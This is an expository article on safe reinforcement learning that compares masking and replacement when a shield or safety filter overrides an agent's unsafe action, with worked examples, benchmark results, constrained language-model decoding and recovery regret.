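# Choosing a Safe Replacement Action When a Safety Mechanism Overrides an Agent

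## How a safety mechanism overrides an agent's action

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Some of the actions it tries can do damage, so engineers often add a safety mechanism that checks the agent's actions before they take effect and prevents the unsafe ones. Computer scientists tend to call this mechanism a shield, control engineers a safety filter, and aerospace engineers run time assurance. A car at speed or a drone in the air cannot simply do nothing, so if the mechanism stops one action, the system has to execute another.

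Training alone does not remove the need for a safety mechanism. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and that penalising bad actions does not guarantee the agent will avoid them later. Another common approach trains the agent to keep expected harm below a set limit, but this still permits a catastrophe on a rare run if the average stays low.

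### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some *state*, which for a car might be its position and speed. The agent picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action.

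Agents are supposed to care about more than the next reward, so the quantity they try to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step from now, and 8.1 two steps from now.

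The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action in the current state and following a specified policy afterwards. It equals the expected reward of the first step plus γ times the expected return from the next state. An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore still have a high Q-value if it leads to a state with a high expected return. The same action can have different Q-values under different policies, because the policy determines which actions follow it.

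### Why an action can be unsafe long before any harm

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, uses the term *failure set* for the states that a system must never enter, such as a car off the road or a crashed drone. A state outside this set can still be unsafe, because failure may already be unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car near a cliff, which has to slow down long before anyone could detect a fall.

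In this example, the car is 34 metres from the edge, driving straight at it at 20 metres per second, and its controller picks a new action every half second. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, which is 400/16, or 25 metres. If it brakes now, it covers 9 metres in the next half second and needs 16 more to stop, with 25 available. If it coasts instead, it covers 10 metres and has 24 left, one fewer than it needs. Even if it then brakes fully, it goes over the edge two seconds later at 4 metres per second.

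Coasting was unsafe because it used up the car's last chance to stop, even though the car was on firm ground the whole time and would remain there for two more seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) works through the same problem with a wall in place of the cliff. If the maximum braking deceleration is 1 unit, the highest safe speed at distance d from the wall is √(2d), and a collision is inevitable at any higher speed.

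A *controlled-invariant set* is a set of states that the system can stay inside forever under some policy. The states in which the car's stopping distance is no longer than its distance to the edge form such a set. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the car travels, so the condition holds until the car stops, and a stopped car can stay stopped. Hsu and colleagues call a controlled-invariant set a *safe set* if it contains no failure states. The largest safe set, often written Ω\*, contains every state from which the system can stay safe forever. Control theorists also call it the viability kernel, and writers on shields call it the winning region.

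The *safe action set* follows directly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define it, for a state s inside Ω\*, as

A_safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow from taking a in s lies in Ω\* }.

An action counts as safe only if every state that can follow it is safe, including unlikely ones. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone on a grid, in wind that sometimes pushes it sideways. When the drone is in a cell diagonally next to a building, flying north would normally take it past the building, but a gust could push it into the wall, so flying north is unsafe. If this rule would leave no safe action, designers can instead count an action as safe when the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the most careful behaviour afterwards.

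For a world with finitely many states, a computer can find Ω\* by working backwards. It starts with the failure states and marks them as dangerous. Next it marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment could respond in a way that leads to a marked state. It repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. The unmarked states are Ω\*, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions in the model. (For a realistic environment that number can itself be enormous.)

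An unsafe action can be less obvious than stepping off a cliff. Alshiekh and colleagues apply their shielding method to a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Water may enter at up to 2 litres per second, and there may be no outflow. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank still has room.

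### What a mechanism can verify

Computing Ω\* exactly is often infeasible, especially for systems with many continuous variables. Finding *some* safe set is easy, but it is hard to find one large enough for the system to do its job. A robot that never moves never hits anything in a static room, but it is of little use. Early self-driving prototypes would sometimes take the off-ramp because they could not establish that merging into moderately busy traffic was safe.

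In practice, a mechanism works with *verified safe actions*, those that it can show to be safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The mechanism computes a set that includes every state the system could reach after the proposed action, and possibly some it couldn't. It then checks that this whole set lies inside a safe set that the designers worked out beforehand, or that some sequence of further actions leads from there to a known safe resting point. The check may reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one.

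A safe action can fail the check, as the cliff example shows. Many mechanisms test an action by simulating whether one particular *fallback policy*, a controller built only to keep the system safe, could still do so afterwards. Suppose the car's fallback policy brakes gently, at 4 metres per second per second, so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the car is 55 metres from the edge and coasts for half a second, it has 45 metres left. Coasting is safe because full braking would stop the car in 25 metres, but the mechanism overrides it because the fallback policy could not stop the car in time.

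The safety guarantee holds only if the mechanism's model is correct. If the model leaves out black ice, the car's guarantee does not cover it. Similarly, the mechanism cannot respond to an obstacle that the camera failed to recognise. The calculations below assume that the model is correct.

A mechanism that could recognise the entire safe action set could be *least restrictive*, meaning that it overrides an action only if the action is truly unsafe. Oh and colleagues give two conditions for this. The output must always be a safe action, and it must equal the agent's proposal if that proposal was safe. Neither condition determines which safe action to execute when the proposal was unsafe, so two mechanisms can meet both conditions and still steer in opposite directions after every override.

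### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were overriding controllers before the practice was used in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, present it as a way to install new control software in a running plant without relying on that software to keep the plant safe. They sort a plant's states into operational states, mishaps, and hazardous states in between, and compare a safety margin to distance from a cliff edge. In the standard Simplex design, a complicated controller runs the plant while a monitor checks for problems. When the monitor detects one, a switch hands control to a simple, trusted controller.

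Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

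The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system took over, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On the F-16 that system has a single manoeuvre, and engineers did not design it to find the best way to continue the training flight. Pilots trusted it partly because they knew the manoeuvre from their own training.

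Shields came from a different field, formal methods, whose researchers derive software from logical specifications so that they can prove it correct. Roderick Bloem and colleagues first proposed generating a shield automatically and attaching it to an existing system, and in 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents. Könighofer and colleagues see shielding as a case of supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s and studies how one controller may disable certain actions of another. They also credit Fulton and Platzer with developing related ideas independently. More recently, *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed safety filters for chatbots. In an imagined conversation, the filter changes the chatbot's answer so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

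Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can come before the agent and remove unsafe actions from the available options (*masking*), or come after the agent and swap an unsafe choice for a safe action (*replacement*). In their basic version of replacement, the substitute is an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action, which is enough for the safety proof but does not take into account the reward the agent was trying to earn.

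### A robot, an obstacle and seven steering notches

For example, a wheeled robot might meet an obstacle ahead and slightly to its left. The robot can brake or steer to any of seven notches, from −3 (hard left) through 0 (straight ahead) to +3 (hard right). The table gives the Q-value of each safe steering action, assuming the robot follows the best safe policy afterwards and the discount factor is 0.9.

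| Action | Safe? | Return with the best safe continuation |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (hard left) | yes | 8 |
| −2 | no | none |
| −1 | no | none |
| 0 (straight on) | no | none |
| +1 | yes | 4 |
| +2 | yes | 3 |
| +3 (hard right) | yes | 2 |
| brake | yes | reward of 0 now; the robot stays where it was |

We can imagine that the left passage is the shorter way to the robot's goal, which would explain why hard left is worth so much more than any action on the right. The table lists no return for braking because that return depends on what the robot does next. Braking earns 0 for that step and leaves the robot facing the same obstacle with the same eight options. For simplicity, we assume that the mechanism can verify all five safe actions.

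The agent proposes notch 0, which would send the robot straight into the obstacle. The mechanism blocks this action and must select one of the five safe actions for the robot to execute instead.

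## Masking and replacement compared

In the steering example, masking would remove notches −2, −1 and 0 from the agent's available actions, while replacement lets the agent propose notch 0 and then substitutes one of the five safe actions.

### The two definitions

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and let V(s) be the set of verified safe actions in that state. Masking sets the probability of every action outside V(s) to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. Krasowski and colleagues write the resulting policy as

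π_mask(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), where the sum runs over all b in V(s),

for every a in V(s), and 0 for all other actions. This division, or *renormalisation*, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. It preserves the ratios between safe actions, so an agent that was twice as likely to turn hard left as to brake still is.

Under replacement, the agent draws a proposal a from its unchanged policy, and the system executes

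a, if a is in V(s), and ψ(s) otherwise,

where ψ is the replacement rule. The rule may always give the same action in a given state, or it may pick one at random. Some rules also take the rejected proposal into account.

Let u be the probability that the agent's proposal fails the check, and let ρ(a | s) be the probability that the rule then picks a. The executed policy is

π_rep(a | s) = π(a | s) + u · ρ(a | s), for every a in V(s).

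Each safe action keeps the probability the agent gave it, and the replacement rule determines how to divide the probability u that the agent gave to unsafe actions.

Neither definition works if V(s) is empty. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) add a default policy for that case. Masking also fails if an agent always proposes notch 0, because its safe actions all have probability zero and there is nothing to renormalise. Replacement still works in this case.

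### The steering example with probabilities

Suppose the robot's agent proposes notch 0, which is unsafe, with probability 0.5, −3 with probability 0.2, +1 with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 0.1. The three safe proposals have a total probability of 0.5, so masking divides each of their probabilities by 0.5, which doubles them. Replacement leaves them unchanged and reassigns the 0.5 from notch 0. Always braking adds all of it to braking, a uniform random choice adds 0.1 to each of the five safe actions, and the nearest-notch rule adds all of it to +1, which is one notch from 0, while −3 is three notches away.

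| Action | Agent's proposal | Masking | Replace with braking | Replace with a random safe action | Replace with the nearest safe notch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 (unsafe) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| brake | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All four executed policies are equally safe, but they behave differently. The robot takes the left passage 40% of the time under masking and goes right 70% of the time under the nearest-notch rule. Masking selects hard left, the action with a return of 8, most often here, but only because the agent already gave that action some probability. It raises the probability of +1 by just as much, although +1 has a return of only 4. Masking preserves the agent's preferences, including mistaken ones.

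There is also a replacement rule that gives the same result as masking. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the mechanism can simply ask it to draw again, and repeat this until a safe action comes up. The robot then ends up at −3 if the agent draws it the first time (probability 0.2), or draws notch 0 once and then −3 (0.5 × 0.2), or draws notch 0 twice and then −3 (0.5² × 0.2), and so on:

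0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

The same sum gives 0.4 for +1 and 0.2 for braking. In general, redrawing changes the probability of each safe action from π(a | s) to π(a | s)/(1 − u), which is the masking formula, because 1 − u is the total probability of the safe actions. Redrawing takes 1/(1 − u) draws on average, which is two here but would be a hundred if 99% of the agent's proposals were unsafe.

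For a single decision by a fixed policy, masking is equivalent to one particular replacement rule. In practice, the two approaches differ in what the mechanism has to compute, how much access it needs to the agent, and what happens during training.

### What each method needs

Masking requires knowing all of V(s). If the list of actions is finite, the mechanism usually checks each one, so the robot's mechanism would run eight checks at every step, even when the agent was about to take a harmless action. Eight checks are manageable, but some lists are far longer. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) mentions that the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions.

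If the designers have already established that braking is safe, a mechanism that replaces unsafe actions with braking needs to check only the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues consider a fallback controller the only feasible option when a situation is too complex or too urgent to compute V(s) in time. Masking also works poorly during training if the mechanism can verify only one or two actions, because the agent would have almost nothing to compare.

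Some replacement rules need more computation than this. To draw uniformly from the safe actions, the mechanism has to know all of them, just as it does for masking. The nearest-notch rule needs an intermediate amount, because the mechanism can check notches outwards from the proposal and stop at the first one that passes.

Replacement also requires less access to the agent. It needs only the agent's output, so engineers can apply it to a finished policy, a program whose inner workings they cannot see, or a human pilot. Masking has to intervene in the step where the agent turns its preferences into a choice. Shperberg and colleagues point out that engineers can mask a fully trained policy too, but they need its action probabilities. For training, Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular learning algorithms have masked versions that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra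 input. Without such a version, masking can be hard to add, whereas replacement just overwrites the action. However, Könighofer and colleagues warn that careless overwriting can slow the agent's exploration.

### Masking while the agent learns

Many agents learn by a *policy-gradient* method. A neural network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. To mask an action, programmers replace its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes its probability practically zero.

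Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions whose logits are equal, so each has probability 0.25. Suppose the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update is proportional to 0.75 for the first logit and −0.25 for each of the others. If the third action is masked, the remaining three have probability 0.33 each. The update is then proportional to 0.67 for the first logit, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and 0 for the third, so the agent learns nothing about the masked action.

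The gradient computed through the mask is also provably a valid policy gradient. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is differentiable too, and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The updates therefore improve the policy that the system executes.

"A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms" reports experiments in which agents harvested resources in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, on maps from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24 squares. Most actions in the game are invalid rather than dangerous. On the largest map, a random choice of which unit to command is valid about once in 300 tries. Masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map. Agents that were instead penalized for invalid actions reached 40 only on the smallest map, with one of the four penalty sizes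 tested, and averaged 1 or less on the larger maps. The experiments compared masking with penalties and did not test replacement.

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17. The agent picked an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. This is expected if updates never adjust the scores of masked actions. Engineers who train an agent with a mask should plan to keep the mask in deployment.

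Training without a mask has the side effect of suppressing some valid actions. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), updates that lower the probability of an invalid action in one state also lower it in states the agent has not yet visited, because the network uses the same internal features for many states. For instance, a robot that learns not to drive straight at obstacles might become less likely to drive straight across an open floor.

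*Q-learning* methods estimate Q-values and choose the action with the highest estimate. A masked version considers only the actions in V(s), both when it chooses and when it learns. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for a towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, b), where b ranges over V(s′).

The restriction to V(s′) keeps estimates for unsafe actions out of the target. Suppose the robot rolls up to the obstacle for a reward of 0, and the best safe action there has a return of 8. The estimate for rolling forward should then move towards 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the network's initial estimate for notch 0 at the obstacle were 12, the target without the restriction would be 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The error would persist because the agent would never get to try notch 0 and correct the estimate.

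### Masking continuous actions

A real steering wheel can turn to any angle, so a mechanism cannot check each one. It needs a description of V(s) as a geometric shape and a way to keep the agent's choices inside that shape.

Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple method for this, which they describe as the first for continuous actions. The full range of actions and the verified safe actions must both form boxes with the same centre and with sides parallel to the axes, and the mask shrinks the large box onto the small one. If the wheel turns from −3 to +3 and the safe range is −1 to +1, the mask divides every choice by three. A choice of 3 becomes 1, and a choice of 0.9, which was already safe, becomes 0.3. Unlike masking of discrete actions, this changes safe choices as well as unsafe ones. (An agent that trains with the mask from the start can learn to allow for this.)

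The method cannot handle the steering example because its box would have to be centred on straight ahead, and any such box contains the one direction that leads into the obstacle.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking to convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. They tested three masks:

- The *ray mask* pulls each choice towards the centre of the safe set along a straight line. If the safe range is +1 to +3 on a wheel that turns from −3 to +3, the centre is 2. A choice of 0 lies on the side where the full range extends 5 units from the centre and the safe range extends 1. The mask divides its distance from the centre by five, which gives 2 − 2/5 = 1.6.
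- The *generator mask* requires the safe set to be a zonotope, a shape obtained by stretching, flattening and shifting a cube. The agent picks a point in the cube, and the mask maps it to the corresponding point in the safe set.
- The *distributional mask* sets the probability density outside the safe set to zero and renormalises the rest.

Only the distributional mask matches the definition of masking given above, and it is by far the slowest. The renormalised distribution has no simple sampling formula, so the program takes a long random walk through the safe set for every action. On a task with six action dimensions, training with this mask was about 170 times slower than ordinary training, and the researchers left it out of that test.

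Convexity can also reduce the agent's return. The robot can pass the obstacle on the left or the right, so its safe steering angles form two separate pieces, and any convex set that includes both also includes the angles that hit the obstacle. If the designers make the mask allow only the larger piece, from +1 to +3, the agent can never pass on the left. Judging by the returns at the notches, its best return from steering would drop from 8 to 4. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that their masks may not be enough for tasks with disjoint sets of allowed actions.

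### Experimental comparisons

In 2022–23, Krasowski and colleagues benchmarked masking, replacement, and projection, which chooses the closest safe action and which they treat as separate from replacement. One task was to balance an inverted pendulum, and the other was to hold a simulated drone steady while random disturbances pushed it around. The drone could move only in a vertical plane (a "2D quadrotor"). They trained agents with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. The replacement rule picked a safe action uniformly at random. None of the protected agents violated the safety constraints, and on average random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking.

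Most agents did about equally well on the pendulum, so the ranking depends mainly on the quadrotor results, which varied with the learning algorithm. The table gives the trained agents' mean reward for TD3 and for two versions of PPO. Values closer to zero are better.

| Learning algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (continuous actions) | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
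| PPO (continuous actions) | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO (discrete actions) | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

A different method did best in each row. Results also varied a lot between runs. For PPO with discrete actions, the standard deviations were 0.16 for random replacement and 0.14 for masking, both larger than the difference between the two means.

The box-shaped mask puts masking at a disadvantage in the two continuous rows. If the true safe set is tilted or off-centre, the largest box that fits inside it may leave out most of the safe actions. Stolz and colleagues found that in their version of the 2D quadrotor task, the calculation often had no solution when they required a box, and they call the earlier mask unsuitable for that task. The box shape can't explain the result in the discrete row, however, because a mask for discrete actions only removes items from a list.

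Stolz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with their convex masks, using PPO, ten seeds and four tasks. In the task most like the steering example, an agent had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. Random replacement scored −60 on average, while the three masks scored between −20 and +19. On the 2D and 3D quadrotor tasks, masking and random replacement scored about the same. The largest gap was on a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on its total power, where random replacement scored 235, the generator mask 1,444 and the ray mask 1,942.

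One suggestion is that masking does better when the allowed actions make up a fairly large share of all actions. The share was 70% in the obstacle task and 25–28% for the quadrotors. The walker does not fit this pattern, because masking did much better there even though only about 8% of actions were allowed. Training the walker with random replacement took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.6 times for the generator mask and 2.7 times for the ray mask.

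Both benchmarks used a uniform random choice to represent replacement in the main comparison. Masking sometimes beat that rule by a wide margin, but not always. A replacement rule that took return into account might do better than either masking or random replacement.

### Masking many steps in a row

There is a simple argument that masking does not reduce return if the agent trains with the mask. The agent faces the same decision problem with fewer actions, and the best policy for that smaller problem is by definition the best policy that the verified safe actions allow. Könighofer and colleagues add that learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, so long as the shield's restrictions do not change over time. If engineers instead add a mask to a policy after training, renormalising at every step can badly distort whole sequences of actions.

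Language models are the clearest example. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and draws each from a probability distribution. Developers who need output in a strict format, such as a programming language, often mask every token that would make a valid output impossible. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) reports that this is common in commercial systems, including OpenAI's programming interface. The constraint usually concerns format rather than safety, but the structure is the same. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a token is allowed if the text can still end up valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this masking produces only valid outputs, but that it does not always produce them with the probabilities the model itself would give them.

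*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. Any string that starts with 1 is valid, but a string that starts with 0 must continue with 0s. The 17 valid strings are therefore 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model picks each digit independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely, so that all 32 possible strings are equally likely. Among the valid strings, 00000 should then come up 1 time in 17.

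With token masking, 00000 comes up half the time. The mask allows both digits at the first step, so the model still writes 0 first in half of all runs. In those runs, the mask then blocks every 1, so the string must be 00000. Each of the other sixteen allowed strings comes up 1 time in 32.

The discrepancy arises because token masking never restarts a string. Redrawing each digit until it is allowed gives the same result as token masking, just as redrawing single actions reproduced masking for the robot. Discarding the whole string whenever it is invalid and starting again gives the correct 1/17. A string that begins with 0 fails 15 times out of 16, and after each failure the model can begin with 1 instead. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the flaw as committing to an opening even when its most likely continuations are errors, which makes improbable outputs much more common.

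*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula that determines the size of the distortion. Let α be the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at a given step. Masking multiplies the probability of a finished output by 1/α for each step. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and ½ at the next four, so its probability rises 16-fold, from 1/32 to 1/2. For the strings that start with 1, α is always 1, so their probabilities stay the same. In the robot's single decision, masking doubled the probability of every safe action, which preserved their ratios. Over several steps, masking multiplies the probabilities of different outputs by different factors, so the ratios change. *AdapTrack* (2025) treats preserving these ratios between valid outputs as the goal of constrained generation.

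Whether the distortion lowers the return depends on the rewards. Suppose 00000 earns 0 and every other valid string earns 1. The model's own distribution over valid strings would earn an average of 16/17 (about 0.94), while token masking earns 0.5. If only 00000 earned a reward, masking would instead raise the average from 1/17 to 1/2. Any such gain is due to chance, because the mask does not depend on the rewards.

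To get the right distribution one token at a time, the program has to look ahead. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) summarises an analysis by Park and colleagues (2024), whose remedy is called *grammar-aligned decoding*. They multiply each token's probability by its *expected future grammaticality*, the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid output without constraints. In the example, this chance is 1/16 after an opening 0 and 1 after an opening 1. The weights are ½ × 1/16 = 1/32 and ½ × 1 = 1/2, which renormalise to the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. A mask records only whether a valid continuation exists, so it treats 1/16 and 1 alike.

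For a real language model, nobody can compute this chance exactly, because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it from past samples. Discarding whole invalid outputs gives the right distribution but wastes a lot of computation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the waste by recording each opening that has proved invalid and subtracting its probability from later draws, and its samples still follow the correct distribution exactly.

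Token masking can be useful despite the distortion. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that when the constraint matched the programming language the user wanted, masking helped a small model, Gemma-2-2B, more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. Small models also seem more prone to one of masking's failures, in which the model repeats itself endlessly without breaking a rule.

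Another approach is to train the model with the mask in place. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards each complete output a language model generates under the mask and uses these rewards to update the model's policy. A model trained this way on the binary strings could learn to avoid an opening 0, which the mask allows, if 00000 earned a low reward.

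## What makes one safe replacement better than another

After the mechanism blocks notch 0, the robot has five safe actions left, so the mechanism must choose among them by a standard other than safety. Several standards are in use, and they often lead to different choices.

### Competing meanings of "best"

The simplest standard is the highest *immediate reward*. It requires no prediction beyond the next step, but in many tasks it does little to distinguish the safe actions. If the robot earns a reward only when it reaches its goal, all five safe actions at the obstacle earn 0, so they tie.

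A mechanism could instead choose the action with the highest *Q-value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards*. The steering table lists these values, and hard left has the highest, 8. Or the mechanism could choose the action that leads to the highest *return of the executed policy*, which is the return the agent and the mechanism actually receive together, including the effects of the agent's later mistakes and any further overrides. The two values are equal only if the executed policy is optimal from the next step on.

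Other standards do not use reward. One is the *smallest change to the proposal*. In the steering example, this standard selects notch +1, which has half the return of hard left. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls such mechanisms "myopic" because they minimise the deviation at the current step and ignore the return that follows.

Designers of shields have often aimed for the *fewest later overrides* because they want a shield to interfere as little as possible. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) makes this precise by requiring the shield, after a violation, to stop deviating from the controller within the smallest number of steps it can guarantee. If it can't guarantee any number, it must at least make it possible for the deviation to end quickly. In the steering example, each of the four steering actions gets the robot past the obstacle after one override. By this standard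 they are all better than braking, but one with a return of 8 is no better than one with a return of 2.

The last standard is the *largest safety margin*. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) measures a state's margin by the length of the shortest path from it to any unsafe state. Its shield picks the action with the highest expected margin because an agent far from danger should need fewer overrides later. But choosing the largest margin can hurt task performance. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) observes that a policy that always takes the safest action "disregards task achievement entirely". In the robot's case, the obstacle is slightly to its left, so turning hard right would probably leave the most clearance, but that action has the lowest return of the four steering actions.

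In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) measured a conflict between two of these standards. In their simulation, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. They trained an agent without a shield, then added one and optimised the choice of replacement in different ways.

| How the shield chose among safe actions | Cost (lower is better) | Overrides |
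|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| To minimise overrides | 11,791 (+3.7%) | 11.4 (−15.3%) |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 (−5.3%) | 17.4 (+29.1%) |

A likely explanation is that a car that hangs back rarely needs correcting but does its job badly, while a car that follows closely is always near the safety limit. The differences in cost are small, and an agent trained with the shield in place did far better than any of these, with a cost of 6,912.

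Designers can also combine two standards. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a shield for traffic lights that weighs a penalty for poor performance, such as uneven numbers of cars waiting on different roads, against a penalty of 1 for every action it changes. The designers then have to decide how much improvement in performance justifies an override.

### Recovery regret

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of the return lost to replacements. They wanted to improve a mechanism that tests each proposed action by simulating a fallback policy and executes the fallback policy's action if the test fails. In their main example, an agent heading for a goal halts in front of an obstacle it could have steered around.

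They call the measure *recovery regret*. With ψ(s) for the replacement executed in state s, it is

RR = E[ I(s) · ( V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ψ(s)) ) ], where s is drawn from ρ.

- I(s) is 1 if the mechanism overrides the agent in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- V\*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s.
- Q\*(s, ψ(s)) is the expected return from executing the replacement once and acting optimally from then on.
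- ρ(s) is the share of its time that the executed policy spends in s, with later steps counting for less. In symbols, ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

V\* − Q\* is the return lost through this one replacement, and it is zero if the replacement is an optimal action. If the robot spends a tenth of its discounted time at the obstacle and the nearest-notch rule loses 4 units of return there, the recovery regret is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

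The measure depends on which policies "any policy" includes. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish safe policies from policies in general, and their stated goal is to find the best safe one. But they don't limit V\* to safe policies, either when they describe it as the maximum expected reward achievable from a state or when they call it "the optimal V function" in the appendix with their proofs.

Without that limit, the measure can rank replacements wrongly. Suppose the robot could smash through the obstacle and reach its goal early, for a return of 10. V\* would then be 10, and hard left would have a regret of 2 even though no safe action is better. Braking would have a regret of 1, because the robot could brake now and smash through the obstacle one step later, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Braking would rank above hard left because of a collision that the mechanism should prevent.

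The main theorem of Banerjee and colleagues bounds the recovery regret of a planner that searches several steps ahead for a good replacement. The planner may use only states from which the fallback policy can still reach safety. The proof compares its plan with the optimal one and assumes the planner could have chosen the optimal plan, which is true only if that plan also stays within those states.

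From here on, V\* and Q\* cover only policies that take verified safe actions. If they covered all safe policies, recovery regret would also include return lost because the mechanism can't verify some safe actions, and a different replacement rule could not recover that return.

### From single losses to the total loss

Each term in recovery regret assumes everything goes perfectly after the replacement. The performance difference lemma connects these one-step losses to the return the executed policy actually loses. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a short proof and attributes the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

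Let π be the executed policy and V^π(s) its expected return from s. Suppose π takes action a₀ in state s₀, and the system moves to s₁. Adding and subtracting Q\*(s₀, a₀) splits the lost return into two parts:

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = [ V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀) ] + [ Q\*(s₀, a₀) − V^π(s₀) ].

The first bracket is the loss from this step. Both terms in the second bracket begin with the same action, so they have the same expected reward and next states. They differ only from s₁ onwards, where Q\* is calculated for optimal behaviour and V^π for continuing with π. The second bracket therefore equals γ times the expected value of V\*(s₁) − V^π(s₁).

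This is the quantity we started with, one step later, so we can split it again in the same way. After n rounds, the part still to be split has a factor of γⁿ in front of it, and it shrinks to nothing provided that no reward exceeds some fixed size. What remains is

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

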